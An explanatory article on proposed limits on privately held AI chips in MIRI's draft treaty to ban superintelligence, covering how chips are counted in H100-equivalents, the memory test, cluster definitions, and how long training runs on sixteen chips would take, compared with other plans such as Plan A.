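# Limits on private ownership of high-end AI chips in proposals to ban superintelligence

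## What the proposals say about privately owned AI chips

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban attempts to build it, and a few have drafted a treaty to do so. Today's strongest models are developed in data centres with thousands of specialised chips, so such a treaty has to cover chips, including how many a person, university or company may keep without inspection. The two best-known proposed limits are eight and sixteen chips. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

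### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Drawing images and running AI models both require a lot of simple arithmetic done in parallel. MIRI measures chips against the H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company NVIDIA that cost roughly $30,000 in 2025 and performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A chip with half that speed counts as half an H100-equivalent, so a regulator can add up the computing power of different kinds of chips.

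Training is the process that produces a model. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it consists of, until the model does better on its training data. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a very large body of text or other material, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model is called inference.

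The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) An H100 running at full speed performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a single one would need about 32 years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty proposal, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the first of them GPT-4. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and because a larger run of the same kind tends to produce a more capable model. But it is only a proxy for what they care about, and nobody knows at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous.

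The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the usual reasons for targeting chips rather than programs or people. Frontier training needs enormous computing resources, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. Those resources fill large clusters and data centres, which outsiders can monitor far more easily than data or algorithms. MIRI adds that the supply chain is narrow. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes. A government that wants to know where new chips go can therefore start at a handful of factories, but it has no comparable place to start if it wants to know who holds a copy of an algorithm.

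The limit on chip ownership is meant to make a limit on training enforceable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that states prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP (the Strict Post-training Threshold). A run above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) would need approval and monitoring. Authorities could not enforce these rules on a developer whose chips they cannot find, so any collection of chips above a certain size would have to be kept where inspectors can monitor it. The figures eight and sixteen are proposals for the ownership limit, the largest holding of AI chips allowed outside monitoring.

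### From eight to sixteen

The figure of eight comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and they suggest "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" as a possible threshold for international monitoring.

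MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, put online to accompany the book, sets a different limit from the book's eight GPUs. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. A footnote describes this as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" and adds that it is probably still safe for some time yet. This comparison assumes that the book's GPUs were H100s or something close. Eight chips from NVIDIA's faster Blackwell generation, announced in March 2024, would come to well over eight H100-equivalents, so the gap between the two limits may be narrower than it looks.

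The number has since stayed at 16, in both the November 2025 report and the May 2026 summary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also kept it in the version they presented, under the same title as their report, at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. That version omits the draft articles, which are in the longer report, but its main text repeats both the number and the price of sixteen H100s, about $500,000 in 2025.

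The definition of a covered cluster did change. In the online draft, only computing speed counts. The November report also covers a cluster if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. A collection of slow chips with a lot of memory could therefore fall under the second definition but not the first. Scher and colleagues also replaced the institution in charge. The online draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all member states and a fifteen-seat Executive Council. The November report has a coalition whose Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, each able to veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, an expert agency.

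In the online draft, MIRI describes this figure and its other numerical thresholds as best guesses that would need further study before anyone finalised them, and expects that a real treaty might leave them out. It compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left each country to settle the details of nuclear inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI keeps the numbers in the text to make the proposal feel concrete. Readers have argued about this figure more than about the articles around it.

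### Other plans to slow or stop AI

Most proposals limit something other than private ownership of chips. The treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 caps the computing power used for training, as MIRI's Strict Threshold does, but unlike MIRI's proposal it doesn't limit how many chips a person may keep at home. Chapter 8 of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a way to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at roughly human level across all cognitive domains. This would stop development earlier than a ban on superintelligence would, but it differs less from MIRI's proposal in practice than the terms suggest, because Scher and colleagues also want to halt development before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research.

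The most discussed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) released on 9 July and described as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and the world delays superintelligence under supervision until 2040. MIRI's drafts instead propose a halt of indefinite length.

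Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, describes the plan's rules for chips. Its author says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that some of his writing went into the plan. By his account, the factories that make AI chips, the customers who buy them (such as Google) and the data centres that house them would all register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell the chips. Eventually, the chips in those data centres would carry software that lets either the US or the Chinese government stop them from running.

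The duties in that account apply to anyone who makes, buys or hosts AI chips, and it does not specify how many chips a person may own. In one respect it is stricter than MIRI's proposal, because its rule that customers must register, read literally, would cover someone who buys a single H100, which MIRI's limit allows. Ordinary laptops and phones are not covered. According to Astral Codex Ten, if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A contemplates a cap-and-trade scheme or a redesign of consumer chips so that they could not train AI. The cap-and-trade scheme would cap how much hardware the world produces without limiting how much any one household owns.

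Larsen and Dean, who were among Plan A's authors, later proposed a milder measure that would not limit how many chips a company could own. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), they propose that AI companies disclose how they divide up their computing power, with an independent auditor checking, and then shift part of it from research on making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, which they would use to put in place either Plan A or "Plan S", their label for MIRI's agreement.

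The table sets these texts side by side.

| Text | Date | Number | Unit | What happens above it | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, treaty draft | 2023 | A cap on training; none on holdings | Training compute | The training run is unlawful | States |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | 8 | Most advanced GPUs of 2024 | International monitoring begins | Whoever holds the chips |
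| MIRI, online treaty draft | 2025 | 16 | H100-equivalents, by speed | Chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility | States |
| Scher and colleagues, full report | November 2025 | 16 | H100-equivalents, by speed or by memory | As in the online draft | States in the coalition |
| MIRI, summary | May 2026 | 16 | H100-equivalents | As in the online draft | States in the coalition |
| Scher and colleagues, conference version | July 2026 | 16 | H100-equivalents | As in the online draft | States in the coalition |
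| AI Futures Project, Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten's account | July 2026 | None per owner | – | Registration and inspection at any size | Makers, buyers and data centres |
| Larsen and Dean, compute reallocation | November 2026 | 15%, in their worked estimate | Share of a company's computing power | The company moves computing power to other work | AI companies |

### What an owner would have to do

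MIRI's drafts contain three rules that apply to different people and restrict owners to very different degrees. A ban on ownership makes it illegal to have the chips at all. A duty to declare requires someone to report the chips to the authorities but lets them stay where they are. A duty to house the chips in a monitored building allows private ownership but not storage at home.

The main requirement, in Article V of the online draft, is that each member state ensure that every covered chip cluster within its jurisdiction is in a facility that the state has declared to the agency and where the agency can monitor the chips. Inspectors must have physical access, and MIRI suggests that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not spread its chips over more sites than the agency can monitor, and must consolidate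 them if the agency asks. States have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate, inventory and move every cluster above the limit, and to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Nobody may break up a cluster during those 120 days to get under the limit. States must update the register at least every 90 days.

MIRI lists three servers of eight H100s each, in one building, as an example of a covered cluster. A small company with such a cluster would have to move the chips to a declared facility, but it would still own them. Nothing in Article V takes away title, and the draft reserves "relinquishment of AI hardware" for Article XI, as one of the measures that the Executive Council may order once it has found a violation. Article VI also gives sales of AI chips within and between member states a presumption of approval, which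 would make little sense if private parties could not own the chips. The draft does not require owners to be in the same building as their hardware, so the company could keep using its chips remotely, much as customers of data centres already do.

A private owner would have to use its chips on the agency's terms. Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or declarations of what the chips are doing. The agency may restrict how fast the chips run and how quickly they exchange data. If the agency cannot be sufficiently sure that the hardware is not being used for something prohibited, the hardware has to be switched off, and inspectors have to keep checking that it stays off. The drafts therefore do not confiscate chips, but they do take away the owner's control over them.

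Chips that are not part of a covered cluster may stay where they are, provided the holder does not combine or network them into one, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The holder may run existing models and train new ones up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. A holding of exactly 16 H100-equivalents falls under neither rule, because a covered cluster has a capacity of more than 16 and the exemption applies to less than 16. Negotiators would presumably close this gap. The articles apply to a set of chips, whether in one place or joined by a network, and not to everything a person owns, so the term "ownership limit" is slightly inexact.

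Someone under the limit could keep chips without telling anyone, but the proposal as worded would require notice to the agency before they bought or sold any. Article V obliges states to give the agency 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", domestic or international, and no transfer may go ahead unless the agency has had the chance to observe it. Under Article VI, the agency also tracks sales. Read literally, these clauses cover one hobbyist selling a single used H100 to another. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction. MIRI may well have had bulk shipments in mind, and elsewhere in Article V it asks states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips outside covered clusters. The duty to declare a transfer falls on the state, which would have to get the information from the buyer or the seller.

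The outright ban applies to countries that don't join the treaty. Article I allows only parties to the treaty to "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips to anyone in a non-member state. Scher and colleagues keep the same words in their own first article. A firm in a country that refused to sign would be almost entirely barred from having such chips, while a firm in a member state could own a hundred thousand of them under inspection.

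In every version, the duty rests on governments. Article V does not address individuals and sets no penalty for privately keeping seventeen H100s. Each state would have to pass its own law to comply, and it could choose a fine, a licensing scheme or a criminal offence. How harsh the rule would be for private owners therefore depends largely on national laws that nobody has written. The online draft is more explicit about research, because Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency that penalizes people who carry out restricted work.

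### The argument over "eight GPUs"

Critics have often summarized the book's proposal as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs. MIRI's side calls this a straw man. It says the book suggests eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 as a possible threshold, above which international monitoring would begin and the world would start to care whether the owner is using them to bring superintelligence closer.

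The short version is misleading because it leaves out the words "most advanced" and the monitoring. Someone who hears "eight GPUs" may think of gaming machines rather than chips like the H100. Yudkowsky and Soares did not mean computers with two or three graphics cards, and MIRI says it chose the computing thresholds behind the later figure to exclude most household and personal use. Both the book and the treaty would allow ownership above their thresholds under supervision, so a university could own nine such chips, or nine hundred, if they were supervised.

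Still, the critics have a point, because "monitoring begins" understates what the treaty drafts require. Chips kept in somebody's garage would have to be moved, not just inspected there. Scher and colleagues write that the coalition "prohibits large concentrations of chips" outside monitored facilities. For a person who wants to keep a powerful machine on the premises and run whatever they like on it, that is nearly the same as a ban on possession. It is very different from a ban for a company that rents space in a data centre anyway. Much of the disagreement seems to come from each side picturing a different owner.

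In summary, the proposals would let nobody keep more than eight top-end AI chips, or sixteen in the treaty drafts, outside international supervision. That is still severe by the standards of ordinary computer regulation, and it is the rule critics should challenge.

### Political status

No legislature appears to have considered limiting how many AI chips a person or company may own within its own country. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the page that introduces the online draft, reports the closest thing to official interest: members of the US House of Representatives and the Senate have asked the organisation for concrete legislative proposals. The page names no bill or sponsor. MIRI explains there that the draft is meant for a world whose leaders have recognised the danger, and does not predict that anyone would pass it tomorrow. Scher and colleagues also write that the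 political will does not yet exist, but they point to the tens of thousands of people who signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That statement concerns superintelligence itself, so signing it is not evidence of support for a limit of sixteen chips.

Governments have regulated AI chips in other ways, mostly by controlling trade. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that limited how many advanced chips each country in a large middle group, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the cap was about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. It did not limit what Americans could own in the United States. President Trump had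 rescinded the framework by July 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank.

His administration has since introduced its own rules. Astral Codex Ten describes measures from January 2026, tied to the sale of certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, confirm that those customers verify their own customers, and have a third-party laboratory check how powerful the chips are. These duties fall on sellers and would help a future government find private owners, but they do not cap anyone's chip ownership.

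MIRI expects a limit to come late, if it comes at all. In its sketch, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track the AI hardware within its borders. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange information about their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits on training and formalize them in an international agreement. Private owners would therefore probably have to declare their chips some years before they had to move them into a monitored building.

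## How chips are counted toward the limit

The limit is an amount of computing power, so a small company with one server of eight NVIDIA B200 chips would be over it, even though eight is half of sixteen. To apply the limit, an official has to work out how fast the chips are, how much memory they have and whether any other chips belong with them. The rules for this are in *Article II* (the definitions) of MIRI's online draft, and in the version of those definitions that the November 2025 report uses.

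### From a data sheet to H100-equivalents

The official starts with the formula for a chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what it does when it trains or runs a model. The formula has a 2 in it because engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets usually give a figure that already includes this doubling, so the official must not double it again.

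The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for that. Many AI chips have a mode that doubles their speed by skipping zeros when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed, but the formula uses the "non-sparse" speed, which is the speed without this mode.

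An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each counts as two operations, which makes 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The TPP is nearly the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but they are half as long. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184.

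MIRI rounds 989 up to 990, which makes the H100-equivalent 15,840 and the limit 253,440. The difference is only about a tenth of one percent, but it means that sixteen real H100s count as 15.98 H100-equivalents, so they fall just inside the exemption as far as speed is concerned. Without the rounding, they would count as exactly 16, where the drafts leave a gap.

The formula matters more for chips whose advertised speeds are hard to compare. The GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card NVIDIA released in 2025, counts as about 0.42 of an H100, although its advertised speed of 3,352 trillion AI operations a second looks like more than three H100s. The advertised speed is for 4-bit numbers in a mode that skips zeros. Without the skipping, it falls to 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by 4 for the 4-bit numbers gives a TPP of 6,704.

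The drafts leave open which score an official should use for a chip that scores differently at different bit lengths. NVIDIA's B300, for example, is about six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its 4-bit score is 50% higher. American export controls use the same formula and take the highest score. *Article II* has no such rule for chips, though it has a similar one for the size of a training run, which counts as the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. It defines the H100-equivalent both as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and as a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions give the same count for an H100 but can give different counts for a B300. Negotiators could fix this by copying the export rule.

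The word "effective" in the definition's phrase "aggregate effective computing capacity" is also a little misleading, because TPP is a theoretical maximum and a real training run may get only about half of it. The maximum is probably still the better measure. An official can read it from a data sheet without testing the owner's chips, and the owner can't lower the count by using them inefficiently.

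### Why eight newer chips can be too many

A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second without skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 36,000, or about 2.27 H100-equivalents. The eight in the company's server come to about 18.2, which is over the limit of 16. If the company removed one chip, the remaining seven would come to 15.9, just under the limit.

A limit written as a plain number of chips would therefore loosen whenever manufacturers released a faster model. This is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares specify GPUs "from 2024" in the book. Without the year, "eight of the most advanced GPUs" would have gone from meaning eight H100-equivalents to about eighteen when the B200 replaced the H100 as the best chip available. Fixing the year prevents this, but 2024 was an awkward choice because NVIDIA announced the B200 that year. The treaty drafts avoid the problem by tying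 the unit to one product, the H100 SXM, the version built into servers. NVIDIA also sells a slower plug-in card under the H100 name, which counts as only about three quarters of a unit.

The table applies the count to five NVIDIA products, using NVIDIA's specifications. The last two columns show the largest number of each product that someone could keep together without forming a covered chip cluster, first based on speed alone and then based on both speed and the memory test.

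| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Most chips, speed only | Most chips, speed and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB version | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 180 | 7 | 7 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 419 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 | 37 | 37 |

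The examples of covered clusters in *Article II* range from moderately over the limit to far beyond it. A group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips comes to about 30 H100-equivalents, and NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips, comes to about 180.

### The memory test

The definition in the November 2025 report originally included only the speed test. MIRI announced the addition of the memory test in an April 2026 blog post, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. A cluster is now covered if it exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit, which is 1,280 gigabytes of "accelerator memory".

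The A100 shows why speed alone was a weak test. It dates from 2020 and is about a third as fast as an H100, but the larger version has as much memory. Under the speed test, someone could keep fifty of them in one room, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total. Memory limits the size of the model that a group of chips can train, because the chips have to store the model's parameters and several working numbers for each one. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Fifty A100s could therefore hold a model with 250 billion parameters, while 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes, could hold one with 80 billion. These figures leave no room for the data being processed.

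MIRI was worried about distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Each site calculates changes to the model's parameters from its own share of the training data, and the sites then combine their results. The original definition covered such a network because the sites work together. But an official who found one site might see only a dozen chips, which is below the limit, and the owner could deny that the site was part of a larger network.

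MIRI estimated the effect of the memory test with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has yet tried. It found that the test would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and would force the developer to use five times as many sites. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on the extrapolation, and because MIRI published them in a short summary before releasing the full research. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, since the same fifty A100s would now need four sites instead of one.

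The change would also restrict ordinary owners. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the number of H200s someone may keep would fall from sixteen to nine. A company that bought twelve H200s for a permitted use would be over the limit, even though they are no faster than twelve H100s.

Desktop computers with a lot of shared memory are a harder case. Apple has sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory shared by the main processor and the graphics processor. People buy such machines partly because they can run large AI models that do not fit on a gaming card. Three of them have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which is over the memory limit, although their combined speed is less than one H100-equivalent.

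Those three machines form a covered cluster only if shared memory counts as accelerator memory, which the text does not specify. In the same post, MIRI describes the new limit as applying to "high-bandwidth memory", the usual name for the stacked memory in data-centre chips like the H100. Gaming cards and Apple's desktops do not have it, so the three machines are exempt if the limit covers only high-bandwidth memory. If it covers any memory that a graphics processor can use, they are not exempt, and the official would also have to decide whether to count the whole pool or only the part available for graphics.

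Article V describes a covered cluster as one with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents and does not mention memory, so an owner could argue that three slow desktops are exempt even if the definition covers them. The purpose of the memory test also favours exempting them. A secret network of such machines would have plenty of memory but would be so slow that its operator would need a very large number of them to finish a large training run. Negotiators could apply the memory test only above some minimum speed, which would exempt the desktops and still cover the fifty A100s.

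### Which chips belong together

The official also has to decide which chips to count together. Under the definition, chips form a networked cluster, regardless of who owns them, if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on something together.

If a company has ten H100s in Leeds and ten in Lisbon, and the two offices have ordinary internet connections and do separate work, the official counts the chips as two sets of ten, and both sets may stay where they are. If the company leases a 100-gigabit line between the offices, the twenty chips become one covered cluster. They also become one cluster if the company keeps its ordinary connections but uses both offices for a single training job over a weekend. The drafts do not say whether the chips still count as one cluster after the job finishes.

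If a design firm and an unrelated laboratory each owned one of these sets of ten and kept them on different floors of the same office building, each owner would be well under the limit, but the building would hold twenty chips. The example in *Article II* of three servers in one building mentions neither a cable between them nor a common owner. If sharing a building is enough, the firm and the laboratory would be part of a covered cluster, even though neither did anything to create it and they might not know about each other's chips.

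Neighbours whose chips are counted together may not be able to solve the problem by having one of them move out. The rule against breaking up a cluster to get under the limit is meant to stop a company from hiding a large cluster in several small offices, but it could also apply to a laboratory that moved across town to get away from its neighbour's chips. The rule also treats similar owners differently depending on where their chips were to begin with. A company with twenty H100s split between offices in Leeds and Lisbon may keep them, while one with all twenty in Leeds may not send half to Lisbon to get under the limit.

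The problem is smaller in a commercial data centre. A customer's single H100 in a building that houses thousands would be part of a covered cluster, but the state would have to declare that building anyway. The customer would have to accept monitoring but would not have to move the chip.

The drafts also don't say how close together chips have to be to count toward the same limit. The example shows that chips in one building are close enough, but it doesn't settle whether chips in two buildings on a university campus, or in two warehouses on the same street, are too. A university where several departments each own a few servers would need to know this.

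The connection test sets a threshold of 25 gigabits a second, but the definition leaves unclear how to measure it. MIRI chose this figure because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. A typical H100 server, for example, has a network connection of 400 gigabits a second for each chip. But the definition refers to the sum of the bandwidth between machines. If the official adds up the connections across a whole network, thirty homes with one-gigabit connections would exceed the threshold. MIRI's explanation compares the figure with a single home or office connection, which suggests that it had individual links in mind. The definition also leaves unclear whether the official should count a cable's capacity or its actual traffic.

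The opening words of the definition create a broader problem because they cover "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. The tests of place, connection and joint work define only a networked cluster. Read literally, any seventeen H100s in the world are a set, so the tests would be unnecessary and the company with twenty chips in two countries would be over the limit. MIRI probably didn't mean this, because Article V's permission to keep small stockpiles outside monitored buildings would make little sense if every set of chips counted wherever they were. But the literal reading would make the rule a true limit on ownership, and negotiators should rule it out if they don't want one.

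### Which processors count as AI chips

The definition in *Article II* also covers less obvious products. A chip must be made with a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, which has been in commercial use since about 2011, so the chips in almost any recent computer meet this requirement. It must also be "designed primarily for AI computations", though hardware designed for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. GPUs count, as do NPUs, the small AI processors in many new phones and laptops, and Google's TPUs. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

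These criteria are somewhat inconsistent. Gaming cards are mainly for graphics, but the definition includes GPUs without distinguishing between types. The examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", but some supercomputers, such as Japan's Fugaku, use general-purpose processors and have no GPUs.

Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so in their commentary they rely on the total. The agreement requires monitoring if someone could configure the chips to train or run AI models and the chips together exceed the limit. This works well for a single machine such as a laptop, which is so slow that it hardly matters whether its processor is an AI chip.

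This count works less well when an official adds up every chip in a building. Microsoft requires laptops sold under its Copilot+ label to have an NPU that performs at least 40 trillion operations a second. With 8-bit numbers, that is a TPP of 320, about a fiftieth of an H100's. An office tower with 800 such laptops would contain a little over 16 H100-equivalents in NPUs alone. Nobody at MIRI seems to want such offices inspected. A contributor to the online draft, replying to a reader's criticism, wrote that restricting consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible, whereas having to ban the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad".

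The same person expected the treaty to treat the most powerful desktop GPUs as AI chips, at least those that NVIDIA markets for AI work, because they are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures of performance. They described these views as weak and said the technical agency would have to decide. The RTX 5090's score of 0.42 suggests that the same reasoning would apply to the best gaming cards. A card classified as an AI chip would count toward the total for its location, and the rule on advance notice of transfers would apply when the owner sells it. Keeping one at home would still be legal, since a single card is far below the limit.

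A minimum score for each chip would remove the laptops from the count. For instance, if the annex excluded every processor with a TPP below 1,000, the office tower's total would drop to zero, but the RTX 5090 would still count. However, someone could then collect any number of chips just below the minimum. Training a large model on slow chips takes more space, electricity and cabling, but a determined developer might accept that to stay out of the count. An annex could address this by exempting slow processors only while they remain inside ordinary laptops and phones, so that a warehouse full of them wired together would still count.

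## Why sixteen, and what a different number would allow

In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues give four reasons for setting the ownership limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Someone with that much hardware would need an impractically long time to complete a prohibited training run. Whatever they could train in a realistic time would probably pose minimal risk, provided that governments also stop research into better AI methods. Very few individuals own so many chips, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because smaller groups of chips are harder to find.

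Small clusters are hard to find, which favours a high limit, but the aim of ruling out prohibited training favours a low one. Whether sixteen is a good compromise depends mainly on how long training takes.

### How long a training run would take

The ownership limit restricts how fast someone can compute without being monitored, while the training thresholds restrict the total number of operations in a run. Dividing a threshold by an unmonitored owner's computing speed gives the time that owner would need to reach it.

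An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve 50 percent of this maximum in a training run, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. For sixteen chips, this gives:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

At this speed, the owner reaches the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times as high and takes 731 days, or about two years. The drafts count each 8-bit operation in full, so an owner could not make a run look smaller by training at low precision.

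The table repeats the calculation for other holdings. Scher and colleagues give only the 7.3 days and the two years. The other times are calculated from the same assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Time to Monitored Threshold (10^22) | Time to Strict Post-training Threshold (10^23) | Time to Strict Threshold (10^24) | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 3.1 × 10^22 |
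| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.1 × 10^24 |

In practice, training could take several times longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, took roughly 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same speed at this kind of arithmetic. That is less than a third of the speed Scher and colleagues assume. At DeepSeek's pace, sixteen chips would need about eight months to reach 10^23 FLOP and six and a half years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek used about two thousand chips, though, and sixteen may lose less time passing data between them. Newer chips could also shorten training, because some compute twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If training worked as well with 4-bit numbers, a holding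 that counts as 16 H100-equivalents could reach the Strict Threshold in one year.

Scher and colleagues call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which seems fair today. Developers usually finish a run within months, partly because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. But the agreement is meant to halt progress in both, so an owner would lose less by taking two years. Someone who has spent $500,000 on sixteen chips could probably also afford the electricity. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a talk published in August, compares the power consumption of one H100 with that of an average home.

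The limit does much less to keep training runs below the Monitored Threshold, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge people could reach on undeclared chips. They chose 10^22 partly because a run of that size would take sixteen H100s about a week, which they consider long enough that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. Models trained with that much compute have also seemed innocuous so far. Because they chose this threshold with sixteen H100s in mind, its fit with the ownership limit is not independent evidence for setting the limit at sixteen.

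### The gap for post-training

In the same notes, Scher and colleagues do not compare the ownership limit with the Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP. By their arithmetic, sixteen H100s would reach that threshold in about 73 days. A company could therefore break the rule without owning any chips that had to be in a monitored building.

This rule is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them, so they set the post-training threshold ten times lower than the one for new models.

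On monitored chips, that may be right. An owner of sixteen unmonitored chips would break the law, first by not reporting the run when it passed 10^22 and then by exceeding 10^23, but would have enough hardware to do it. In their notes on the definitions, Scher and colleagues claim that the ownership limit makes an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow", which is reasonable if the run takes two years but not if it takes 73 days.

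Lowering the limit to eight H100-equivalents would only extend the time needed to reach the post-training threshold to 146 days. Extending it to two years would require a limit of about 1.6, which anyone with two H100s would exceed. Negotiators could instead raise the threshold, but that would permit the larger modifications they wanted to prevent.

Memory limits narrow the gap somewhat. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known models available for download, has 671 billion parameters, while sixteen H100s can hold only about 80 billion for training. This is a partial obstacle, because methods that adjust only a small part of a model need much less memory. The draft also sets the limit for each post-training run but doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together.

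Because of this gap, the sixteen-chip limit is suited to enforcing only one of the two prohibitions on training. For the other, the agreement would rely on owners obeying the law or on someone reporting those who don't. The gap does not show that sixteen chips are dangerous. A run of 10^23 FLOP is about a fortieth of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and how much it could improve an existing model depends on the method, which is one reason the agreement also restricts research.

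### Why no number satisfies every aim

A government that cared only about enforcement would choose a much higher limit. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, similarly find that facilities that nobody deliberately hides remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and become much harder to find below that. They caution that this figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

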